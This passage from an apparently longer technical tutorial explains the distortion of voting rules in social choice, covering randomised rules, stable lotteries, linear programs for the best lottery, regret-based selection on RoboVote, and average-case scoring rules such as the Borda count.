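The common scale is essential. Suppose every alternative is somebody's favourite. Any lottery over the m alternatives gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1/m, and without a common scale, one of that alternative's supporters could care about it far more than everyone else cares about anything. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the distortion would then be at least about m. No rule could therefore do much better than a uniform draw.

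### A limit for every lottery

Boutilier and colleagues prove that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below √m/3, even on the unit-sum scale. Suppose the voters form √m equal groups (assuming the numbers divide evenly), each with a different favourite, and rank the other alternatives arbitrarily. The probabilities of the √m favourites add up to at most 1, so the lottery picks at least one favourite, a*, with probability at most 1/√m.

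Now suppose that a*'s supporters care only about a*, and everyone else is indifferent, with a utility of 1/m for each alternative. The welfare of a* is at least n/√m from its own supporters and, including the others, at most 2n/√m. Every other alternative has at most n/m. Expected welfare is therefore at most

(1/√m)·(2n/√m) + n/m = 3n/m

and the distortion is at least (n/√m) / (3n/m) = √m/3. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues note that a closer look at the same analysis gives √m/2. The rankings show that there are √m camps but not which camp cares, and a lottery can't give all of them a high probability.

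### The harmonic rule

Boutilier and colleagues get close to this limit with a rule that picks an alternative uniformly at random half the time and uses the randomised harmonic rule the other half. The harmonic rule picks each alternative with probability proportional to its harmonic points. They prove that the combined rule's distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

We write h(a) for the total harmonic points of alternative a. The proof uses two facts. First, an alternative in k-th place is worth at most 1/k to a unit-sum voter, so the welfare of a is at most h(a). Second, each voter gives out 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points, which is at most ln m + 1, so the alternatives have at most n(ln m + 1) points in total.

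Now let a be the alternative with the greatest welfare, and compare its points with the threshold

T = n√((ln m + 1)/m)

If h(a) is at least T, the points-based half of the rule is enough. The rule picks a with probability at least

½ · T / (n(ln m + 1)) = 1 / (2√(m(ln m + 1)))

and expected welfare is at least that fraction of a's welfare.

If h(a) is below T, then a's welfare is also below T. The uniform half of the rule contributes an expected welfare of n/(2m) whatever the utilities are, so the ratio of a's welfare to the rule's expected welfare is again at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

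With 100 alternatives, the threshold is about 0.24 points per voter. An alternative that scores above it wins at least 2.1% of the time. An alternative that scores below it has welfare of less than 0.24n, which is about 47 times the 0.005n that the uniform half provides.

The extra factor of √(ln m) is a real weakness of the rule, since its distortion does grow like √(m log m). Boutilier and colleagues also constructed a much more intricate rule with distortion of order √m·log* m, where log* m is the number of times you must take the logarithm of m to get a result of 1 or less. It grows so slowly that, with base-2 logarithms, it is only 5 when m is 2^65,536.

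### Stable lotteries

Ebadian and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a rule that first draws a shortlist, a *committee* of k alternatives that should represent the voters well. Otherwise, the shortlist might include none of the alternatives that a large group ranks highly, which would greatly reduce total utility if that group had strong preferences and everyone else were indifferent.

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*, explain this kind of representation in terms of money. Each of the n voters has one dollar, and each of the k committee seats costs n/k dollars. A voter will contribute to a seat for alternative a only if they prefer a to every current member. A committee is *stable* if no alternative can collect enough to buy a seat.

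Sometimes no committee is stable. In one example, six voters fill three seats, so a seat costs $2. Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank a, b and c in a cycle (a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b) and put d, e and f below them. Voters 4, 5 and 6 rank d, e and f in a similar cycle and put a, b and c below them. Any committee of three has at most one member from one of these trios. If a is the only member from its trio, voters 2 and 3 both prefer c to the whole committee and can buy c a seat. The other cases work the same way.

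Choosing the committee at random solves the problem. A coin toss decides which trio gets two seats, and each trio's seats go to randomly chosen members of that trio. The number of voters who prefer c to the whole committee then averages 2/3, well below 2, and the same holds for every other alternative. A *stable lottery* is a lottery over committees for which this average is below n/k for every alternative.

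Cheng and colleagues proved that a stable lottery always exists. Ebadian and colleagues give a short version of the proof, based on later work by Jiang and others. It uses a zero-sum game in which a defender names a committee of k alternatives and an attacker names one alternative. The attacker's payoff is the number of voters who prefer that alternative to the whole committee. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter which player commits to a lottery first, so we can assume the attacker does. The defender can then draw k alternatives independently from the attacker's lottery, filling any seats left empty by duplicates with arbitrary alternatives. The attacker's alternative and the defender's k draws are k + 1 independent draws from the same lottery. By symmetry, the chance that a given voter strictly prefers the attacker's draw to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1). The attacker's expected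 payoff is therefore at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k. Since the defender can achieve this against every lottery, the minimax theorem implies that one lottery over committees achieves it against every alternative.

The idea generalises maximal lotteries. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) describes a version in which the shortlist is k independent draws from a single lottery over alternatives. When k = 1, this lottery is a maximal lottery.

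The *stable lottery rule* uses committees of size √m. Half the time it draws a committee from a stable lottery and picks one of its members at random, and half the time it picks uniformly from all m alternatives. Its distortion is at most 2√m, for the following reasons:

1. Take any alternative a and any committee. A voter who doesn't prefer a to the whole committee likes some member at least as much as a. A voter who does prefer a has a utility of at most 1 for it. So the total welfare of the committee's members is at least a's welfare minus the number of voters who prefer a to all of them.
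2. With a stable lottery, that number averages less than n/√m. Let W₁ be the expected welfare of a random member of the drawn committee. Since there are √m members, √m·W₁ is at least SW(a) − n/√m.
3. Let W₂ be the expected welfare of a uniform pick. It is at least n/m, so √m·W₂ is at least n/√m, which covers the shortfall in step 2.
4. Adding the two gives √m·(W₁ + W₂) ≥ SW(a). The rule's expected welfare is ½(W₁ + W₂), which is at least SW(a)/(2√m).

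The proof assumes only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. Both are also true of unit-range utilities, so the guarantee holds on either scale. On the unit-range scale, the harmonic rule's distortion is of order m^(2/3)·(log m)^(1/3), which grows faster than √m.

Voters may well object to a rule that ignores their ballots half the time. Ebadian and colleagues point out that any fixed share of uniform picks, however small, keeps the distortion of order √m, though with a larger constant. Adjusting the size of the committee limits the increase. If the share is ε and the committee has k members, the same argument bounds the distortion by the larger of k/(1 − ε) and m/(kε). With 100 alternatives, committees of 30 and a uniform pick only 10% of the time, the bound is about 33, compared with 20 when the rule picks uniformly half the time.

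### The guarantees for 100 alternatives

| Rule | Bound on distortion | With m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, Condorcet rules, maximal lotteries | none | unbounded |
| Plurality | at most m² | 10,000 |
| Any deterministic rule | at least m(m−2)/4 | 2,450 |
| Uniform lottery | m | 100 |
| Harmonic rule, half uniform | at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)) | 47 |
| Stable lottery rule | at most 2√m | 20 |
| Any randomised rule | at least √m/2 | 5 |

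Even a distortion of 20 promises only 5% of the greatest possible welfare, and no rule based on rankings can promise more than 20%.

The formulas are also uninformative for small numbers of alternatives. With three alternatives, 2√m is about 3.5, which is worse than the 3 that a uniform draw guarantees. The formula for the harmonic rule doesn't beat a uniform draw until there are 15 alternatives. Ebadian and colleagues show in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that exact calculation gives much better figures for small m and can change which rule looks best.

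### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, the rankings reduce to a single number, the share α of voters who prefer a to b. Suppose this share is 60% and utilities are on the unit-sum scale. If a's supporters care only about a and b's supporters are indifferent, average utility is 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. If instead b's supporters care only about b and a's supporters are indifferent, it is 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b. Electing a therefore has a distortion of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and electing b has a distortion of 4. In general, electing an alternative preferred by a share α of voters has a distortion of (2 − α)/α. Among deterministic rules, majority rule therefore gives the best guarantee, and its distortion falls from 3 at an even split towards 1 as the vote approaches unanimity.

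A lottery can balance the two risks. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues show that the best probability for a is

β = α(2 − α) / (1 + 2α(1 − α))

If a has 60% support, it should win with a probability of about 57%, which makes the loss factor 1.48 in both extreme cases. An even split is the hardest case, with a distortion of 1.5.

With two alternatives, the unit-range scale of the previous section gives each voter a utility of 1 for one alternative and 0 for the other. The majority winner always maximises total utility on this scale, but only because the scale assumes everybody cares equally. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues loosen the scale so that each voter's preferred alternative has a utility of 1 and the other can have any utility from 0 to 1. Random dictatorship, which gives an alternative with 60% support a 60% chance of winning, is then optimal, and its distortion is never more than 4/3.

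Manski (2024) asks what a planner can learn from a vote when some utilities are known, in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*. Everyone lives under the status quo, so the planner may be able to measure how well off people are. Nobody has experienced the proposal, and the planner knows only what share of people voted for it. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can be compared between people, and that everyone votes for the option they prefer.

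Suppose everybody's utility under the status quo is 0.7, and 60% vote for the proposal. Its supporters must expect between 0.7 and 1 from it, and its opponents between 0 and 0.7. So its average utility is between 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. This range includes 0.7, so the vote doesn't show which option is better. Manski proves that this holds for any vote result and any distribution of utility under the status quo.

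A cautious planner could use *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the better option is smallest. Keeping the status quo could fall short by up to 0.88 − 0.7 = 0.18, and adopting the proposal by up to 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28. The planner should therefore keep the status quo, even though 60% voted against it. Under this criterion, the proposal wins when its vote share exceeds average utility under the status quo. If that average were 0.4, the proposal would need just over 40% of the vote. The threshold rises with average utility because people who are already well off have less to gain from a change and more to lose. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure with a threshold of this kind.

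Other writers are more optimistic about majority rule. Manski quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1977 that people with little at stake are less likely to vote or to try to persuade others, so elections do reflect strength of preference. That argument depends on voting being voluntary, while Manski assumes it is compulsory. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato called it "a mild assumption" that the majority's choice also has the greater total utility. The assumption holds when the median and the average of voters' utility differences favour the same option. It fails in the five-voter example, where the median voter prefers A by 0.05 but B is better by 0.29 on average.

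## How is the best choice for a given set of rankings computed?

The guarantees in the previous section hold for every possible set of rankings. A rule designed to handle the hardest sets may do much worse than necessary on easy ones. Suppose all voters submit the same ranking of 100 alternatives, with A on top. A then has the greatest welfare whatever the utilities are, so always choosing it has a distortion of 1. The half-uniform harmonic rule picks A only about 10% of the time. If the voters get no utility from any other alternative, the rule loses about 90% of the possible welfare on average.

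Boutilier and colleagues were therefore most interested in a rule that finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for the rankings voters actually submit. No other rule has lower distortion than this *instance-optimal* rule on any set of rankings, so any upper bound proved for another rule also applies to it. In 2015 they did not know whether its distortion was of order √m. The bound of 2√m later proved for the stable lottery rule shows that it is. No formula gives the best lottery, so a computer has to search for it.

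### The worst utilities for a given lottery

The first step is to find out how badly a given lottery can do. Infinitely many utilities are consistent with a ranking, but Ebadian and colleagues prove that only m of them matter for each voter. In the worst case, each voter values their top r alternatives equally, at 1/r each, and the rest at nothing. The number r can differ between voters. The proof for a lottery p with a finite distortion d goes as follows:

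1. For every alternative a and all consistent utilities, SW(a) − d·SW(p) is at most 0, where SW(p) is the lottery's expected welfare. In the worst case it equals 0 for some a. The worst utilities are therefore those that make this difference as large as possible.
2. The difference is a sum of one term per voter, uᵢ(a) − d·uᵢ(p), so one can maximise each voter's term separately.
3. Any unit-sum utilities are a weighted average of "top r" utilities. If a voter's utilities in order are v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, the weight on "top r" is r(vᵣ − vᵣ₊₁), with vₘ₊₁ = 0. For an A supporter with utilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the weights are 5% on "A only", 20% on "A and B equally" and 75% on "all three equally".
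4. The voter's term is linear in the utilities, so its value is the same weighted average of its values for the "top r" utilities. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so at least one of the "top r" utilities is as bad as the original ones.

All three forms can occur together. Suppose three equally large camps rank A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, and a deterministic rule picks A. In the worst case, the first camp is indifferent among all three, the second splits its utility equally between B and C, and the third cares only about C. Counting one voter from each camp, C has a welfare of 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 and A has only 1/3, a ratio of 5.5. The rankings are symmetric, so picking B or C would have the same worst-case ratio. No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below 5.5 with three alternatives. For these rankings, choosing among the three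 at random with equal probability has a distortion of 11/6, or about 1.83.

### The best lottery for the five voters

In the five-voter example, three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. Everyone ranks C last, so the best lottery never picks C. It picks A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p.

If A is the best alternative, the lottery does worst when A's three supporters care only about A and the other two voters are indifferent. A's welfare is then 3⅔, and the lottery's expected welfare is 3p + ⅔. If B is the best alternative, the lottery does worst when B's two supporters care only about B and the other three voters are indifferent. B's welfare is then 3, and the lottery's expected welfare is 2(1 − p) + 1.

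Raising p reduces the loss in the first case and increases it in the second. The best lottery makes the two losses equal:

- 3⅔ = d·(3p + ⅔)
- 3 = d·(2(1 − p) + 1)

The solution is p = 27/49 and d = 49/31. The best lottery picks A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. Its distortion is about 1.58, compared with 3 for always choosing A and 5.5 for always choosing B. The randomised harmonic rule, which wastes some probability on C, has a distortion of 1.88 on these rankings.

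C raises the distortion even though the lottery never picks it. Without C, an indifferent voter would have a utility of 1/2 for each of A and B instead of 1/3, and the distortion would fall to the 1.48 found earlier for a 60% majority.

With the original utilities, the 55–45 lottery has a loss factor of 1.39, slightly worse than the coin toss's 1.34.

### Two linear programs

With more voters and alternatives, there are too many relevant cases to list by hand. One can instead compute the best choice using *linear programs*, which are problems of minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those unknowns. Standard software can solve very large linear programs.

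For a fixed lottery, the worst-case utilities can be found with a linear program. Boutilier and colleagues write β for the share of the greatest possible welfare that the lottery should guarantee, so β is 1/d. Their program finds the utilities that minimise the lottery's expected welfare minus β times the welfare of the best alternative. The lottery meets its guarantee if this minimum is not negative. But the designer also has to choose the lottery, and the problem is then no longer linear because it contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown utilities.

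They remove the products by using *duality*. Every linear minimisation problem has a partner, its dual, which is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. In the dual's constraints, the probabilities are not multiplied by utilities. One dual solution with a non-negative value is enough to show that the minimum is non-negative, without testing all consistent utilities. The designer can therefore add the dual's unknowns to the original problem and have the software find the lottery, β and a dual solution together. This takes a separate copy of the dual for each alternative that might be best. Each copy has about nm unknowns, so the whole program has about nm².

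Ebadian and colleagues presented a simpler program at a conference in May 2024. It needs no duality, because the "top r" result reduces each voter's worst case to a choice among m possibilities. For every voter i and alternative a, the program has an unknown δ(i, a) that must be at least as large as each of the m terms

(1/r)·(1 if a is in i's top r, otherwise 0, minus d times the lottery's probability of picking from i's top r)

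The sum of δ(i, a) over all voters must not exceed 0 for any a. The only remaining products are d times each probability p(a), and the program replaces each of these with a single unknown q(a). Since the probabilities add up to 1, the q's add up to d, so the program minimises their sum. Dividing each q by that sum gives the probabilities. In the five-voter example, q is 27/31 for A and 22/31 for B.

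The program so far has about nm unknowns and about nm² constraints. Because the terms for one voter's different alternatives are largely the same numbers, keeping running maxima of them cuts the constraints to about nm as well. For 1,000 voters and 50 alternatives, this reduces the number of constraints from about 2.5 million to about 50,000.

A group that prefers to keep its existing rule can also check how risky the rule's choice is by computing its distortion. Ebadian and colleagues do this without a linear program. They guess a value d for the distortion and, for each alternative, add up the largest term from each voter. If any total is positive, the distortion is higher than d. Searching over values of d then gives the exact distortion in time of order nm·log(nm).

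In tests on artificial elections with 1,000 voters and 30 to 50 alternatives, the new linear program was between 5 and 32 times as fast as the 2015 one. With 60 alternatives, the new program always finished in under 150 seconds, while the 2015 program failed to finish within three hours under all but one model of voters' preferences. The 2015 program was faster only on some small elections in which voters prefer alternatives close to them on a line.

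They also ran both programs on 7,742 real sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, with up to 14,081 voters or 1,080 alternatives. The median time was 0.84 seconds for the new program and 52 seconds for the old one. The new program solved 99% of the cases in under a minute, though five took more than an hour. Either program is fast enough for a group of friends choosing a restaurant, but the speed matters more to researchers who want to compare other rules with the best lottery on thousands of elections.

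### Exact guarantees for two to five alternatives

Finding a rule's distortion over all possible rankings is harder, because the rankings vary along with the utilities. Ebadian and colleagues do this for randomised scoring rules, which are also strategyproof if higher positions never earn fewer points. They observe that in the worst case, a voter who values two alternatives equally ranks the one with less total welfare above the other. This moves points to the worse alternative without changing anyone's utility. The set of alternatives that a voter values then determines the voter's entire ranking, so there are at most 2ᵐ − 2 types of voter for m alternatives, or 30 for five.

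The unknowns are the shares of voters of each type. These shares affect both the winning probabilities and the welfare of the alternatives, so the problem again contains products of unknowns. The authors know of no fast method for solving it, but standard software solves it for up to five alternatives.

An iterative method finds the best scoring rule. It starts with any rule and computes the rankings and utilities on which that rule does worst. It then finds the rule that does best against all the bad cases collected so far, and repeats. This took at most nine rounds. A separate search for rankings on which even the best lottery does badly gives a lower bound for every possible rule.

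| Distortion | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Randomised harmonic rule | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Randomised Borda count | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Harmonic rule, half uniform | 1.71 | 2.28 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
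| Best deterministic scoring rule | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |

With five alternatives, the best randomised scoring rule guarantees 40% of the greatest possible welfare, and the best deterministic one about 9%. The general formula for the stable lottery rule, 2√m, gives a guarantee of only 22%. No rule can guarantee more than about 43%, so computing a special lottery for each set of rankings adds little to the worst-case guarantee here. It helps more on easier rankings, like those of the five voters.

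The best randomised rules give heavy weight to first places. With three alternatives, the best rule gives 0.78 of each voter's points to their first choice, 0.19 to their second and 0.04 to their third, compared with 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 under the harmonic rule.

The half-uniform harmonic rule has the best growth rate of any randomised scoring rule as m increases, but the plain harmonic rule does better throughout the table. To see why, suppose every voter submits the same ranking of three alternatives and cares only about the first. The plain rule picks the first alternative with a probability of 55%, so its loss factor is 1.83. The half-uniform rule gives more probability to the other two and picks the first only 44% of the time, so its loss factor is 2.28. This is already higher than 1.99, the plain rule's worst case over all rankings.

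The uniform half protects against neglecting a good alternative that few voters rank highly. With three alternatives, the plain rule already picks each one at least 18% of the time, so adding the uniform half does more harm than good. With 100 alternatives, the plain rule may pick one as rarely as 0.19% of the time, while the uniform half guarantees each a chance of at least 0.5%.

### Regret instead of distortion

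A group that votes only once may not accept a lottery. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, looked for the best deterministic choice and measured it in two ways. One was distortion, which reflects what fraction of the possible welfare the group may lose. The other was *regret*, which is the greatest possible difference in welfare between the best alternative and the chosen one, divided by the number of voters.

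For a single chosen alternative x, the regret is easy to calculate. Take any rival y. Each voter who prefers y to x can value y at up to 1/(y's position) and x at nothing, while in the worst case everyone else values the two equally. So

regret(x) = the largest value, over all rivals y, of (1/n) × the sum of 1/(y's position) over the voters who prefer y to x

In the five-voter example, A has a regret of 2/5, because two voters rank B first. B has a regret of 3/5. The distortion follows from the regret:

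distortion(x) = 1 + m·n·regret(x) / (number of voters who rank x first)

This gives 1 + 3·5·0.4/3 = 3 for A and 1 + 3·5·0.6/2 = 5.5 for B, as before. A is better on both measures here, but dividing by the number of first places can make their results very different. In the previous section's three-voter example, each voter has a different favourite and everyone ranks the compromise X second. X has no first places, so its distortion is infinite. Its regret is 1/3, since at most one voter prefers any given rival to X, and each of the other alternatives has a regret of 4/9. A rule that minimises regret therefore elects X, which a rule that minimises distortion would never do.

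The regret rule resembles an older voting rule called maximin (unrelated to Rawls's maximin), which picks the alternative whose worst defeat in a pairwise vote is smallest. The regret rule does the same, except that a vote for y over x counts for less when the voter ranks y low.

Worst-case regret also behaves differently from distortion. If half the voters want one alternative and half want another, whichever wins may give the other half no utility, resulting in a regret of 1/2. The plurality winner's regret never exceeds 1/2, however many alternatives there are, whereas the distortion of deterministic rules grows with m².

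### Choosing several alternatives

Sometimes a group wants a set of k alternatives, such as a committee or a shortlist. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that a voter's utility for a set is the utility of their favourite member. If five voters choose five alternatives, the best set includes everyone's first choice. Adding up the utilities of all the members could instead fill the set with the favourites of three voters and leave the other two with nothing. The assumption suits a shortlist from which each person will use one item, but it works less well for choosing restaurants for a series of group lunches, since everybody has to eat at all of them.

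Choosing a larger set doesn't always improve the guarantee, because the best set of that size improves too. For lotteries over sets, the worst-case distortion is at least √m/2 until k exceeds roughly √m. For deterministic choices, the regret can be as high as 1/2 until k reaches m/2.

Beyond that point, picking the k alternatives with the most first places minimises both distortion and regret, as Caragiannis and colleagues point out in the conference version of the paper. A rival set then has room for every alternative left out, so in the worst case every voter whose favourite is missing loses a full unit of utility. Picking the alternatives with the most first places keeps the number of such voters as low as possible.

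For smaller sets, finding the set with the lowest regret or distortion is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. A direct search for the best 3 alternatives out of 50 would compare each of the 19,600 possible sets with every other, which takes about 384 million comparisons. Caragiannis and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer program (a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) and solved cases of this size with 15 voters in less than 10 seconds.

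They then tested how much welfare the two rules lose on average, with 8 voters, 10 alternatives and sets of one to four alternatives. In one experiment they drew the utilities at random, and in another they took them from more than 50,000 people's ratings of jokes. In a third they combined real rankings, for example of kinds of sushi and T-shirt designs, with random utilities that fitted the rankings. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting.

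Minimising regret gave better results than minimising distortion in every experiment, even when the results were measured by distortion. It also beat nine established voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count, in every case except the choice of a single joke. The average regret was generally below 0.1, compared with a worst case of 0.5.

The paper gives no theoretical explanation for this. One plausible reason is that the distortion rule divides by first places, which counts against compromises that would please most people. The joke ratings are the strongest evidence, since only they record how much real people liked each option. The regret rule's only loss was on these ratings.

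### RoboVote and full rankings

These results led the researchers to use the regret rule on RoboVote, a free website for group decisions, which Procaccia announced in *RoboVote* (2016). Spice, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes the site as a joint project of researchers there and at Harvard. For questions with a correct answer, such as which stock will rise most, the site used a different method, meant to find the answer most likely to be correct.

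For matters of taste, regret had the advantage of being easy to explain. Caragiannis and colleagues quote the site's explanation to users that its chosen set maximises total value up to an error of 0.2, on a scale where all voters' values for all alternatives add up to 1, and that no other set has a better guarantee. For the five voters, the error stated for A would be up to 0.4.

RoboVote could also return a full ranking of the alternatives, using the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. Benadè, Procaccia and Qiao asked in *Low-Distortion Social Welfare Functions* whether a ranking could be chosen for high total utility instead. This is difficult because a voter's utilities for the alternatives don't determine their utility for a ranking. For example, a voter may care mostly about who comes first in a ranking of job candidates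 if there is one post, or about the top three if there may be three.

The model gives each voter a weight for every position j, which can represent the chance that exactly j posts become available. A voter's utility for a ranking is the weighted sum of their utilities for the sets containing its top one, top two, top three candidates and so on. The rule's input includes neither the weights nor the utilities, so distortion takes the worst case over both. Utilities for sets may also reflect overlap, as when two candidates work in the same area and the second adds little.

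Even so, they prove that a randomised rule can keep the distortion to order √m·(ln m)^(3/2), which is not much more than when choosing a single alternative. The result requires that a set never be worth more than the total value of its parts. Without this condition, a voter might care only about getting one particular pair into the top two places, and their ranking might not reveal which pair. No rule could then do much better than guessing.

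The rule in the proof returns a completely random ranking half the time, and Benadè and colleagues don't recommend using it. For practical use, they computed the deterministic ranking with the lowest distortion, which took up to a couple of minutes for 10 alternatives. By January 2018, 98.3% of the votes on RoboVote had 10 or fewer alternatives.

For longer lists, they tested simpler methods in simulations with 10 voters. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule both came within 1% of the greatest possible welfare on average. However, the simulated voters' utilities varied around a quality score that all voters shared, so these voters agreed with each other more than voters in a divided electorate would.

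## Which rule does best on average, and can it be learned from data?

The Borda count did well in those simulations even though its distortion is unbounded. A designer who knows roughly how much people value their first, second and third choices can express that knowledge as a probability distribution and look for the rule with the highest average welfare, instead of planning for the worst case.

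### Points equal to expected utilities

The average-case model of Boutilier and colleagues assumes that every voter's utilities come from the same distribution, independently of other voters' utilities. It also assumes that the distribution is *neutral*, meaning that swapping the names of the alternatives doesn't change it. A voter's utilities don't have to add up to 1, and their utility for one alternative may depend on their utility for another.

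If a voter ranks x in k-th place, that voter's expected utility for x depends only on k, and we can call it sₖ. The other ballots are irrelevant because voters are independent, and the name of x is irrelevant because the distribution is neutral. The expected welfare of x is the sum of the numbers sₖ for the positions in which voters rank it. So the best rule is a scoring rule that gives s₁ points for first place, s₂ for second, and so on.

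No other rule based on rankings has higher expected welfare under these assumptions. Unlike in the worst case, lotteries don't help here, because a lottery's expected welfare is an average of its alternatives' expected welfare and can't exceed that of the best one.

Boutilier and colleagues prove the result less directly. They show that the best rule has a set of properties that only scoring rules have, as the economist Peyton Young proved in 1975. Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Rosa Ferrer independently published a similar theorem in 2011, but they also assumed that each voter's utilities for different alternatives are independent. Robert Weber had shown in the 1970s that the Borda count is the best scoring rule for large electorates if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed.

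With two alternatives, majority rule is always best, since a first choice is worth at least as much as a second. In the five-voter example, every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second elects A, which gets 3s₁ + 2s₂ points against 2s₁ + 3s₂ for B. In the model, B's supporters can by chance care far more than A's, as they do in this example, but the rankings don't reveal when this happens.

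### Uniform and exponential utilities

Suppose each utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Boutilier and colleagues find the points with a geometric argument. Put m + 1 random points on a circle of circumference 1. They divide it into m + 1 arcs, which all have the same average length, 1/(m + 1). Now cut the circle at one of the points and straighten it into a line from 0 to 1. The other m points are then m independent uniform utilities, and on average they are evenly spaced:

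m/(m + 1), (m − 1)/(m + 1), …, 1/(m + 1)

Multiplying all the points by the same positive number, or subtracting the same number from each, doesn't change who wins. We can therefore replace these points with m − 1, m − 2, …, 0, which is the Borda count.

Other distributions lead to other rules. An *exponential* distribution produces many small utilities and a few large ones. With mean 1, these utilities behave like waiting times, in hours, for buses that arrive at random, once an hour on average. If you are waiting for three such buses on different routes, the first arrives after 1/3 of an hour on average, the second 1/2 an hour later, and the third an hour after that. So the expected utilities of a voter's third, second and first choices are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Subtracting 1/3 and dividing by 3/2 gives 1 point for first place, 1/3 for second and 0 for third.

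The difference matters if seven voters rank A, B, C and four rank B, C, A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| Exponential rule | 7 | 6.33 | 1.33 |
| Expected welfare, uniform utilities | 6.25 | 6.50 | 3.75 |
| Expected welfare, exponential utilities | 14.17 | 13.17 | 5.67 |

If B wins instead of A, seven voters lose the difference in utility between their first and second choices, and four voters gain the difference between their first and last. If first place is worth 1 and last place 0, B is better when second place is worth more than 3/7. Second place is worth 1/2 under the uniform distribution, so B is better, and 1/3 under the exponential one, so A is better.

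A designer who declares all utilities equally likely still has to make this choice, because the winner depends on how utilities are scaled. If each voter's utilities add up to 1 and every way of dividing that total among three alternatives is equally likely, the expected utilities are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. These give the points of the exponential rule, so A wins. If each utility is uniform between 0 and 1 with no fixed total, B wins.

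Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that with three alternatives the Borda count does best on average for any symmetric distribution of utilities, because the middle one of three draws then lies, on average, halfway between the other two. This confirmed a conjecture by Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer. With more alternatives, the shape of the distribution matters even if it is symmetric. For seven alternatives and normally distributed utilities (the bell curve), the best points from first place to last are about 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1. The Borda count gives 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33, −0.67 and −1, so it gives too little weight to first and last places. Pivato says that which distribution fits real voters is an empirical question.

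### When nobody knows the distribution

Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* that no rule does reasonably well under every distribution. For any fraction, however small, there are rankings and two distributions on the scale from 0 to 1 for which no single alternative achieves that fraction of the best expected welfare under both.

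They therefore look for a rule that doesn't use the distribution's median ν but has a guarantee that depends on it. Their rule, *binomial voting*, gives the k-th ranked alternative points in proportion to the chance of getting at least k heads in m coin tosses. Each of a voter's m utilities has at least an even chance of reaching the median, so the points reflect how likely the k-th highest is to reach it.

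With three alternatives the points are 7, 4 and 1, which are evenly spaced, so the rule is again the Borda count. With ten alternatives, second place is worth 99% as much as first, fifth place 62%, sixth place 38% and ninth place 1%. This is similar to having each voter approve the top half of their ranking, but with a gradual drop in points around the middle.

Binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the best expected welfare. A voter's points, written as probabilities, average 1/2 over the alternatives. The winner must do at least as well as the average alternative, so its probabilities add up to at least n/2 across the n voters. Each voter's expected utility for the winner is at least ν times the corresponding probability, so the winner's expected welfare is at least νn/2. The best alternative's expected welfare is at most n.

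This guarantee is weak. Picking an alternative at random also satisfies it, because the mean of any distribution between 0 and 1 is at least half the median. The theorem rules out very bad results for one deterministic rule but doesn't show that the rule makes good use of the ballots. Gonczarowski and colleagues improve the guarantee by letting the designer use more facts about the distribution, such as its quartiles. As the designer learns more of these facts, the rule approaches the best scoring rule for that distribution.

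The best rule for one distribution of utilities can do arbitrarily badly under a slightly different one. But Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that the Borda count stays close to the best possible expected welfare for every distribution sufficiently close to uniform, so a designer who believes utilities are roughly uniform can be more confident in using it.

Even the Borda count's worst case improves if voters' rankings are partly random and voters are less likely to misorder two alternatives when they care more about the difference. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the count's distortion then has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of alternatives.

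### Correlated voters and large electorates

Voters' preferences are not independent in practice. Gonczarowski and colleagues give the example of US politics, where someone whose favourite candidate is a Republican will probably prefer another Republican to a Democrat. They add that some alternatives are stronger than others.

Similarity between alternatives can change which one has the highest welfare in the eleven-voter example. If B and C belong to the same party, the seven A supporters may have a utility of 1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. A then wins by 7 to 4.7, with B getting 0.7 from these voters and 4 from its own supporters. If A and B belong to the same party instead, the seven may value B at 0.9, and B wins by 10.3 to 7. A scoring rule ignores the names of the alternatives, so it elects the same one in both cases.

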